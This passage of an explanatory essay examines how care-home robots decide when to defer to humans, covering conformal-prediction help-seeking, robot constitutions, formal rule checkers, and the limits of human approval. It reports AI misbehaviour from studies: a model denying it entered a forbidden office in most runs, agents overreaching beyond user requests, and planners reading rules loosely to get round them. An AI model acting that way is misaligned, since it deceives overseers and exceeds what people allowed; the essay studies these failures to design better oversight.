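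However, a high score wouldn't show that a model chose well. Ng and Kasneci say that there is no universal right answer for how a culturally sensitive robot should behave, and that the survey describes what people tended to choose rather than what they ought to choose. A robot that perfectly copied a country's preference for high-status people would leave more homeless patients waiting. Many people would say that status shouldn't matter in rehabilitation and that a robot should toss a coin if the two patients' needs are equal, but a robot that did this in every country would score zero.

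The measure shows that competent judges can disagree about these choices, but it doesn't show that all answers are equally good. Whether the grandparent or the child goes first can reasonably depend on local custom. Sending a patient to the back of the queue because he is homeless is much harder to defend, even where most people would do it. A national average is also a poor guide to what Mrs Harris would want.

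The study has other weaknesses. A model's choice of whom to save from a car crash may be a poor guide to whom it would choose to comfort. Ng and Kasneci also used only one dilemma for each combination of setting and theme. They always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first, which could have influenced the models. They checked that a modest bias towards the first option wouldn't change their main results, but they didn't repeat the test with the order reversed.

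Most real conflicts are easier than these because people's needs are rarely equal. If Mr Dunn has broken his hip and Mrs Harris wants her glasses, people almost anywhere would send the robot to Mr Dunn. Testers could score that choice, and to get it right the robot mainly has to recognise that he is hurt, the skill in which models have improved most. When the needs are equal, the score depends on whose preferences the testers treat as correct. A benchmark can then test whether the robot is consistent, or whether it ignores things like race and wealth, but not whether it gave each person's claim the right weight. If the residents have agreed on an order of priority, the home can at least test whether the robot follows it.

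## Can a robot recognise when to hand a decision to a human?

Suppose the residents have agreed that nobody throws away Mrs Harris's papers without her permission. While tidying, the robot can follow this rule only if its planner recognises that the sheet in its gripper is one of her papers. Otherwise, the robot will put the sheet in the bin without asking her.

All four views depend on recognising when a decision should go to a human. A care home can reserve physical restraint for humans, leave the most dangerous drugs to a nurse or let each resident set her own limits, but the robot or other software still has to spot these cases as they arise. Engineers have made more progress on the related problem of getting a robot to notice that it doesn't know what someone wants.

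### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Much of this work goes back to KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). They were worried about planners that are confidently wrong. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, a planner that picks the metal one may start a fire.

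The obvious solution is to have the model report whether it is certain. Ren and colleagues tried this, but it gave users no way to set how often the robot could be wrong. KnowNo instead checks the model's confidence against the right answers in earlier cases, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works like this:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
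2. The software turns the options into a multiple-choice question and records how much probability the model gives to each letter. Comparing whole sentences would be unreliable, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
3. Before the robot starts work, people collect example situations and mark the right option in each. The software gives every example a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means the model doubted the right answer.
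4. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the software uses it to pick one of these scores as a threshold.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the threshold.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a care home collects 400 examples and accepts an error rate of 15%. The position of the threshold in the list of scores, from smallest to largest, is:

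(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341

If the 341st smallest score is 0.78, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.22. Now Mrs Harris says "bring me my glasses", and the model produces the confidences below. (To keep the table short, it has written three options instead of four.)

| Option | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the reading glasses from the bedside table | 0.48 | Yes |
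| Bring the other pair from the windowsill | 0.31 | Yes |
| Bring two drinking glasses | 0.15 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.06 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which pair of glasses she wants. If the first option had scored 0.81, no other could have reached the 0.22 threshold, and the robot would have fetched the reading glasses without asking.

If Mrs Harris's request is the same kind of situation as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places among them. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In those cases the right option has a confidence of at least 0.22, which meets the threshold, so the robot keeps it.

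This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model often gives the right answer low confidence, the 341st score goes up, the cut-off goes down, and the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B. The system still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

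They also calibrated more strictly than the nominal error rate, because an unlucky set of 400 examples could produce a threshold that is too lenient. This gave them a 99% chance that their particular set would meet the target. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the correct step in which the model had least confidence, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

### What the guarantee depends on

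KnowNo guarantees that the right option will usually be among those the robot keeps. That guarantee extends to completing the task only if the person the robot asks chooses correctly, the description of the room is accurate, and the robot can carry out the step. If the camera system labels a pill as a sweet, the model may assign a high probability to an action that would be right only for a sweet.

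The new situations also have to resemble the examples. A home that collected its examples from residents with good memories would need new ones after opening a dementia ward. That isn't much work, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half and 400 longer tasks in about four hours.

The 85% is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on some requests. Suppose 90% of requests are for everyday things like cups, and the robot gets 90% of those right, while the other 10% are for medicines, and it gets only 40% right. The overall rate is still 85%. The home could calibrate medicines separately and accept a much lower error rate for them, but only if someone thought to do so.

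The results on real robots were good for 2023. In one test, an arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, though the model knew only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as throwing away whichever item was rotten.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Correct plan if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of tasks | 41% |
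| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 62% |

In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target, but it failed to carry out some of the good ones. It also asked for help with two tasks in three, which would exhaust a care worker. However, the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and a simpler method that adds up the confidences of the leading options had to ask in 81% of cases to produce equally good plans.

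### Asking less often and more usefully

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce how many questions robots ask. *Introspective Planning* gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguous requests, so that its uncertainty matches how ambiguous the request is. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner itself so that fewer options pass the cut-off, which led to less frequent requests for help than with other methods. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to teams of robots that coordinate through language models.

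Robots in which a vision-language-action model receives the instruction are further behind. According to *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), most of them carry out instructions without asking anything. This could matter even in a robot with a careful planner. If the planner passes on "put the letter away", the vision-language-action model may choose between the drawer and the recycling box without asking which is meant.

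Asking more questions doesn't help much if they are the wrong ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four leading language models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. A simulated operator knew facts missing from the request. Some changed the best plan, and others sounded similar but made no difference. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones. Their first plans were unworkable in 5–28% of tasks when they had all the facts from the start, and in 58–98% when facts were missing.

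These tests were done on paper, without robots, but a planner in a care home faces the same difficulty. It could ask Mrs Harris which shelf she prefers but not whether she has finished with the letter. Zhou also found that after a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. This weakens KnowNo's assumption that the person asked will correct the mistake.

Google DeepMind now tests its own planners for this ability with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark it introduced in July 2026 for planners that control a robot through other software. The benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human intervention when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The launch post gave no scores for these tests and left them to a separate safety report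 (Utomo, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2*).

The company did publish two other safety scores for the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. It scored 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, up from 47.2% and 51.1% for the April version. But a planner can do well on both and still fail to recognise when to hand a decision to a human.

### Being certain without having the right to decide

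KnowNo detects when a robot is unsure which action a person means. Whether the robot has the authority to take that action is a separate question.

Suppose the care worker says "clear the floor", and an old, tea-stained letter from Mrs Harris's sister is under the chair. The model gives 0.93 to putting it in the bin and 0.04 to putting it in a drawer. Only the first option passes the cut-off of 0.22, so the robot bins the letter. The robot may be right about what the care worker meant, but the care worker had no right to give that instruction, because the letter belongs to Mrs Harris.

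| | The robot may decide | The decision belongs to Mrs Harris |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain what the speaker means** | Takes the dirty cup to the kitchen | Bins the letter without asking |
| **Uncertain** | Asks which of two identical blankets to bring | Asks whether "that old thing" means the letter or the newspaper |

In the bottom right-hand case, the robot asks, but only by luck. It might also ask the wrong person. KnowNo treats any answer as correct, whoever gives it, so the care worker could clear up the robot's doubt by pointing at the letter, and the robot would still put it in the bin without the owner's permission.

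Better planners could make this worse. A planner that always interprets the care worker's instructions correctly is uncertain less often, so the robot asks fewer questions, including about things that only Mrs Harris may decide. *CoFineLLM* trains the planner to keep fewer options, which helps when the robot has to work out which pair of glasses she wants. But it also removes some of the protection her letters had by accident, when the robot was uncertain and stopped to ask.

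A care home could try to make the calibration examples reflect who has authority to decide, by marking "ask Mrs Harris" as the right option whenever a robot is about to throw away a letter. This would help if the model learned to offer that option. However, a 15% error rate is acceptable for glasses but far too high for restraint or insulin. The home could accept only 1%, which would mean using the 397th smallest score instead of the 341st, but the robot would then ask about many more harmless things. The person marking the examples would also need to know already who should make each decision. Data about what people usually want can't establish that, because it depends on who has given permission for what.

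Current benchmarks don't directly test whether a robot recognises that a decision should be left to a human. In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, a planner should ask a question when it lacks information, refuse when the goal is harmful, and call a person when safe handling is beyond the robot's abilities. None of these conditions applies to binning the letter, which needs no further information about the instruction, looks harmless and is well within the robot's abilities. *ARC* (2026), which proposes rules for governing robots after they go into use, similarly calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient, partly because passing it doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

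*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) checks for missing authority by adding a second model that reviews each tool call an AI agent proposes, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. The reviewer's instructions call for referral when an effect is serious and irreversible, and also in cases of "relayed authority" or an "unclear authorization chain". If the care worker told the robot that Mrs Harris's daughter wanted the old letters gone, the reviewer should flag the permission as second-hand and from the wrong person. The instructions also forbid the reviewer to use its memory to fill such a gap, so a record that Mrs Harris let the robot throw out a letter last week would not count as permission today.

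This is much closer to what the care home needs, but the reviewer is designed for AI agents in general and would depend on the planner's description of the room. If the planner describes the letter as "stained paper, floor", the reviewer has no reason to check the chain of authorisation.

### A constitution that the model reads

The care home still has to tell the robot which decisions are reserved for people. It can do this with a robot constitution, a set of written rules that guide or restrict the language model's choices. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) studied constitutions for common-sense limits that are too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. They had a model draft rules from examples of undesirable situations and then amend them to allow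 for exceptions, so people did not have to write every rule.

Suppose the home's constitution includes the rule "never discard personal papers without permission". The planner receives this rule along with the instruction and the scene. If a possible plan involves binning the tea-stained letter, the planner should recognise the conflict and either leave the letter alone or ask.

The advantage of writing the rule in ordinary language is that the model can apply it to things its author never thought of. A takeaway menu isn't normally a personal paper, but a good language model can work out that one with a phone number written on it in shaky handwriting might be, even though no programmer would have listed it.

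The same flexibility makes the rule easier to get around. The planner whose task is to finish tidying also decides whether the rule applies. It might treat Mrs Harris's "oh, do what you like" as permission, or not count putting a letter in the recycling box as discarding it, because someone could still take it out. Neither reading is absurd, so a manager might not notice a problem until several letters had gone.

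A model may also apply a rule much better in a written case than when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these numbers don't measure how often such things would happen in a real home. Still, the results show that a care home can't rely on a written quiz to find out whether its robot will follow the constitution.

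### Rules that other software checks

The alternative is to translate the rule into a formal language and have separate software check every action before the robot takes it. Engineers often use temporal logic, which can express conditions about the order of events, such as "the stove must be off before the robot leaves the kitchen". The rule about papers might become:

at every moment, if the robot discards *x* and *x* is a personal paper, then the owner of *x* has already given permission and has not withdrawn it

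SENTINEL and RoboSafe, both from 2025, use formal rules in different ways. SENTINEL tests planners by expressing safety requirements in temporal logic and checking a planner's proposed steps against them, so it can find a bad plan before a robot carries it out. RoboSafe guards a robot while it is working. It turns safety conditions into short pieces of code that can block an action or make the planner revise its plan. A language model helps to write those conditions from what the robot sees and from stored experience, so the model has some influence over the rules that restrain it.

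A formal rule has to be more explicit than the English one. "Without permission" leaves open whose permission counts, and the care worker might reasonably think that hers does. Whoever wrote the formal version had to specify that it means the owner's. The checking software also applies the rule the same way every time, even if someone argues that a tea stain makes a difference.

But the checker works on symbols, which have to be matched to objects in the room. If the planner proposes to discard item 14, the checker looks up whether item 14 is labelled as a personal paper. That label usually comes from a vision or language model. If the model has mislabelled a letter as a "used napkin", the checker will reason correctly from that label and conclude that no rule applies.

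| Word in the rule | What the planner must interpret under a constitution | What people or other software must supply for a formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Whether putting a letter in the recycling box counts | A list of every bin, box and bag that someone will empty |
| Personal | Whether a menu with a phone number on it counts | A label for each item, and a default for items without one |
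| Papers | Whether the rule extends to a photograph or a birthday card | A list of the types of object covered |
| Permission | Whether "do what you like" is enough, and who may say it | A record of who owns what, who agreed to what, and when the agreement ends |

The first row is easy to underestimate because a robot like HomeBody throws things away by putting them down in a bin. A check that looks for an action named "discard" would let it put the letter in a box by the door, and the cleaners would then throw it away.

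Translation can also introduce mistakes, because a person who can't write temporal logic needs software to turn her rule into a formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee that the translation is correct. The guarantee covers only the meaning of the sentence, so if the daughter dictated the rule instead of Mrs Harris, even a perfect translation would enforce the wrong person's wishes.

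Adding more checks doesn't always help either. *LEASH* (2026) surrounds a robot's model with three gates, and the planner and gates all share one safety policy, which keeps them consistent. But if that policy doesn't cover papers, the gates will protect Mrs Harris's letters no better than the planner alone.

### Drawing the line where a robot can see it

A cruder rule would leave the robot less to interpret. If all paper has to go in a tray, for instance, it doesn't need to know which papers are personal.

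Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot finds 20 pieces of paper a day around the home, two of them personal. If it has to leave personal papers for the residents, but its model fails to recognise 5% of them, it will throw one away about every ten days. If it has to leave all paper, the model only needs to tell paper from everything else, and might fail at that 0.5% of the time. The robot would then throw away a personal paper about every hundred days, but the residents would have 18 menus and newspapers a day to sort through, though some might not mind.

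The home could go further and list what the robot may do without asking, instead of what it may not do. Anything not on the list would go to a person. This protects people in situations that nobody thought of, whereas a list of prohibitions would let the robot act in all of them. Each entry has to pair an action with particular objects, such as taking cups to the kitchen, because "pick up objects" would permit almost anything. The robot would be less useful, since it would have to ask before doing something as simple as standing a fallen plant back up.

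Crude rules work less well for the decisions that matter most. For a robot to leave decisions about restraint to a human, it would have to recognise restraint, which doesn't always involve holding someone down. A robot that stops in Mrs Harris's doorway to replan its route is keeping her in her room, although no step in its plan mentions her. Software could detect some signs of restraint without a language model, such as a person standing within a metre of the robot while it blocks the only exit for more than ten seconds. But it couldn't detect that a robot was keeping her in her chair by wrongly telling her that lunch is late.

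The hardest case is still whom to help first, because the robot can't determine from a rule whether Mr Dunn has fallen. The home could have the robot alert a nurse whenever anyone calls for help, however often they call, so that it doesn't have to judge how serious each call is. But Mr Dunn might then cause a dozen alerts a day, and the nurse could start to ignore them.

Whichever rules the home chooses, the robot will sometimes miss a case it should hand to a human, and the home needs to find out. Relying on the robot's own account would be unwise. In one simulation by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the robot was not supposed to enter a private office. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having gone in, although it knew or suspected that it had. A sensor on the office door would have been more reliable.

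## Does human approval keep the decision human?

Even when a robot hands over every case it should, the night nurse who receives its question may have only a few seconds to answer, one sentence of explanation, and a month's experience of the robot being right. If she approves because of that record, the robot has in effect made the decision.

Most limits on robots depend on a human reviewer. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

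### How long a decision takes

In a hypothetical five-minute task, a robot makes 300 decisions. If a nurse has to approve every decision, she has one second for each. If she reviews one in twenty and spends 20 seconds on each, the 15 reviews take the full five minutes, and the robot acts on the other 285 decisions without her review.

She would also miss most rare mistakes. If three of the 300 decisions were serious errors and she chose her 15 at random, she would have about a 14% chance of seeing even one. Over a month, the home could still learn from these reviews how often the robot goes wrong, but the reviews would rarely save a particular letter.

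People need much longer than a second to judge a request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers who approved or rejected the actions of a software agent. In the paper's main example, a user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoices into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

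Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
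| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The last screen's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen. Approving all 300 decisions in the five-minute task would take two and three-quarter hours at 33.2 seconds each.

A care-home robot could cause the same problem by putting Mrs Harris's letters in a box on Monday and asking the nurse on Tuesday, "May I empty the box by the door?" The request would seem harmless to anyone who didn't know what was in the box.

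Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in a care home than in the experiment. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, a nurse who performed as well as the volunteers with the best screen would stop about 8 of them and reject about 140 safe ones. That might be worthwhile for letters, because a rejected request only leaves some paper on the floor. Rejecting a safe request to bring someone their medicine would be much worse. The nurse might also do worse than the volunteers, because people tend to pay less attention when problems are rare.

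### Asking people more often doesn't always protect them

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and took about eight seconds per action.

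Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked only 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about actions that went too far, they approved 133 of 199. Participants in every group still reported a strong sense of control.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have appreciated. It is harder to explain why, in the standing-rules group, 17 of the 23 people the agent asked about private messages let it read them.

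Constant requests can also lead people to stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, people were shown prompts they couldn't judge, such as a request to run a script with no indication of what it would do.

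### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. A nurse shows it if she follows the robot's bad advice, or if she doesn't check on Mrs Harris because the robot hasn't raised an alarm.

The bias is real, but experts don't accept everything a machine recommends. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25% and sided with the AI. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

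Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the West Point military academy identify a target, read advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets showed less bias than comparable members of the public, though the researchers couldn't show that training caused the difference.

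*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across earlier research. Nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing tasks similar to their real work showed much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging when a nurse has to approve the robot's actions, but less so when a relative or a temporary worker does.

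The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. A robot that accepts "yes" with one tap but requires a typed reason for "no" would therefore probably get more approvals than it should.

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that this can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. Their example is the Vincennes, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it.

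Better robots won't necessarily make approval work better. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The nurse may therefore be least alert when a robot that is almost always right makes a mistake. The machine could withhold advice when it is uncertain, so that she has to think for herself. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led the clinicians to miss more cases.

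### Oversight on paper

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be free to overrule the machine, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they share two flaws. People generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, and training does little to fix this. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, which lets governments and suppliers avoid responsibility and shifts the blame to frontline staff.

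Green's claim about people's abilities seems too strong for experts with enough time, and he describes a case in which staff did catch an algorithm's errors. But his remedy doesn't depend on that claim. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

A care home could apply the same standard on a small scale. Before relying on the nurse's approval, it could mix 20 bad requests with the ordinary ones over a few weeks, with the robot set not to carry them out. If she rejected 12, the managers would know that her review stopped roughly 60% of such mistakes, and they could decide separately whether that was enough for letters and for insulin.

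Without evidence like this, her approval may mainly determine who gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers mostly reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had put up with a recurring fault for weeks.

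In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring computers. They misunderstood the problem, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Much of the news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall but that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

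After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but wouldn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's original emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the crash, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down, so she may have deserved some of the blame, but she had no say in the decision to switch off the emergency braking.

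The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the radiation machine that overdosed the patient in Texas. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had traced them to the software, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The care home should therefore also record who decided that one nurse would handle sixty requests a night. The nurse's name will be on every request she accepted, but Mrs Harris's daughter needs to know who set that workload too.

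### When people take the planning back

People can do more than accept or reject a robot's plan. In *Navigating Task Complexity*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dicke (2026) studied 226 engineering students who typed instructions for a robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had to turn each instruction into a route across a grid with obstacles. The students had one attempt at each task, and software checked the routes.

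The success rate was 51.5% on the easiest task, which was to visit three points in any order. It fell to 33.7% when the points had to be visited in a fixed order without crossing any square twice, and to 22.0% when a fourth point was added.

Some students gave the robot only the goal, while others listed at least three squares for it to pass through. On the easiest task, both approaches worked about equally well. On the hardest, detailed routes succeeded about 35% of the time, 1.61 times the rate of the average instruction, while goals alone succeeded about 15% of the time, 0.68 times the average. As the task got harder, students did better when they planned the route themselves and left the model to translate it into movements.

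The students didn't discover this entirely by themselves, because their instructors had told them that they recommended more guidance on the harder tasks. They also chose their own style of instruction, so those who wrote detailed routes may simply have been better at the task. Newer models could probably handle harder routes alone, which would change when people need to step in. But the study does show the difference between setting a goal and making a plan. A student who asked only for the four points decided where the robot went, and one who listed the squares also decided how it got there.

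Spoken or written corrections can also help. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025) had a robot make a plan from a single video, then let people add goals or point out mistakes in ordinary language. This fixed errors in the robot's interpretation of the video and gave it information it lacked, such as which detail of the task was critical. A nurse who taps "approve" gives the robot no such information about Mrs Harris.

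However, involving people more can backfire. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday jobs such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Those who could edit the agent's plan and control each step fixed some of its errors. But they found this mentally demanding and became less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Plausible plans also misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

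### Designs that leave a person something to decide

A better design can give the nurse fewer questions and more time for each. The table shows which decision she would really keep under each design.

| Design | What the nurse really decides | What the robot still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approving goals and limits in advance | What the robot is for and what it must never do | How to apply them to each case |
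| Asking only before irreversible steps | Whether that loss or risk is acceptable | Everything that leads up to the step |
| Showing alternatives | Which of the listed options to take | Which options to list |
| Showing the consequence | Whether to allow that result | Which facts to report, unless separate software records them |
| Making delay safe | Whether to act, and when | What to do while it waits |
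| Calling for help after a failed action | How to fix the failure | Whether to attempt the action at all |

The nurse can set goals and limits in advance, when no robot is waiting for an answer. Military commanders do something similar when they set the confidence level a system must reach before it recommends a target. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to check each target from Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made much of the decision when they set those levels. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to be alert, but people chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules. A home could make "never" the default for a few actions, such as throwing away handwritten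 paper.

If the robot asked only about decisions that could cause a permanent loss, and only five of the 300 could, the nurse would have a minute for each. The robot also shouldn't save all its questions for the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that seven of eight people interviewed disliked confirming an agent's work only once it had finished, though one said that checking every step would be no better than doing the job herself. With Mrs Harris's letters, the best time to ask would be before they go into the box, while they are still recognisable as letters.

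If the robot asks whether to hold Mrs Harris in her chair or let her walk alone, the nurse has a choice, but the list leaves out walking with her. The nurse should be able to reject the whole list. Better still, she should write down what she would do before seeing it. Writing her answer first would take longer, so the home should save this step for decisions such as restraint.

Hossain and colleagues designed a system in which separate software records what the agent has done, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The software detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. When it could also block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Such a tool could protect people better than an approval button, though people would still have to write the rules it enforces.

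**Delay.** A care-home robot can often wait for a nurse to decide, unlike a plane, which can't stop in mid-air while its pilots work out what has gone wrong. The robot can leave the letters in the room overnight, or help Mrs Harris to sit down before it calls. This design leaves more of the decision to the nurse than the others do, but it can't help when waiting is dangerous, as when a confused resident is heading for the stairs.

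*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a robot that asks a remote person for help when, for example, it drops an object and can't find it. Once the person has solved the problem, the robot continues with its plan. This takes little of the person's time, but the robot would have no reason to ask for help if it threw away the wrong letter, because the physical action would have succeeded.

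### What this means for the four views

People who believe that some decisions belong to humans, however skilled the machine, shouldn't accept a quick tap of approval as a human decision. They want someone to consider Mrs Harris before restraining her, and a nurse can't do that in four seconds using only facts the robot selected. The nurse needs to speak to Mrs Harris, have time to think, and be able to refuse without getting into trouble. A care home could manage this for a few reserved decisions, but not for every scrap of paper.

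People who would give each decision to whoever makes it better would require human approval only if it improves the results. The home should compare the robot alone, the nurse alone, and the two together. Even if the nurse stops more good actions than bad ones, her approval may still be worth requiring when the bad ones would be deadly. But if she mostly overrules the robot when it is right about urgent care, the home should remove the approval step, even if that makes families uneasy.

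The evidence poses the most difficulty for people who would delegate to robots only the decisions that humans can control and answer for. A signature can make it look as though the person responsible understands the system, when that person is a tired nurse approving requests on her phone. On this view, the manager who chose the robot, set its limits and decided how many requests each nurse would get should answer for those choices, and the nurse should answer only for decisions that she had the time and information to make.

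If the people affected should choose what to delegate, the nurse's approval doesn't replace Mrs Harris's. The home also can't rely on asking Mrs Harris whether she feels in control, because Yan's participants felt in control while approving actions that nobody had requested. Each week, the home could show her what the robot did with her permission and ask which of those actions she would have refused.

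## Limits on delegation in law, treaties and company rules

Governments and companies already limit what machines may decide, so the managers and residents of a care home can't give its robot whatever authority they like. Lawmakers wrote most of these limits for missiles, credit scores or factory machines, and few mention robots that take instructions in plain language.

Some limits bar machines from making a decision at all, but many more let the machine decide as long as a person could have stopped it. Politicians tend to call both kinds of limit "human control".

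### The weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), defines these weapons much as Heyns did.

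The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. A human would assess the legal obligations. The people using the weapon would restrict its types of target, area and operating time, and how many attacks it could make by itself. They would be able to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism would disable it automatically. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

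Nothing on that list requires a person to approve each attack. A commander could send a weapon to destroy tanks in one valley for two hours and let it choose which tanks. The draft therefore fits best with the view that people should delegate only what they can control and answer for. It also says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under that rule, a commander couldn't blame the weapon, but he would still struggle to control one whose behaviour he couldn't predict.

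In September 2026, the group's chair said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, according to the United Nations transcript. But if they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the chair said, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The same distinction is useful for care robots. If a care worker tells a robot to throw away "the rubbish" instead of pointing at three letters, the robot chooses what to discard.

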